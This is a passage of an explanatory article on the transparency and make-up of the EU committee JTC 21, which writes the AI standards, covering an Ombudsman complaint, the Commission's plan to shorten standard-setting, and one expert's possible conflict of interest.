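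The process has also drawn a complaint about its openness and who takes part. The worry is that large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, while unions, consumer groups and small firms mostly can't, and that the resulting text has nearly the force of law. According to a background document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the dispute began in December 2024, when the complainant, who was finishing a report on AI standard-setting, sent the Commission a list of questions. The Commission answered on 8 January 2025 and met two of the complainant's representatives a week later. They discussed the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the AI standards.

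The complainant has had some success. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that the committee draws on more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). It also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), an online bulletin from the trade union confederation that aims to bring more people into the work. These are reasonable efforts, but the complaint is about who the experts are and how openly they work, which the number of experts and countries doesn't show.

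In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changing the wider system by cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four and making it easier for smaller firms to take part (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Having more small firms would reduce the influence of the largest ones, but it wouldn't add any unions or consumer groups.

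Batalov's case shows why the complaint is hard to settle. He has spent years helping companies build the kinds of system that the standards cover, and committees need people with that experience. He also works for a company that sells AI services and has a large commercial interest in what the standards require. Without a public record of who proposed what, outsiders can't tell how his experience or his employer's interest affected the text.
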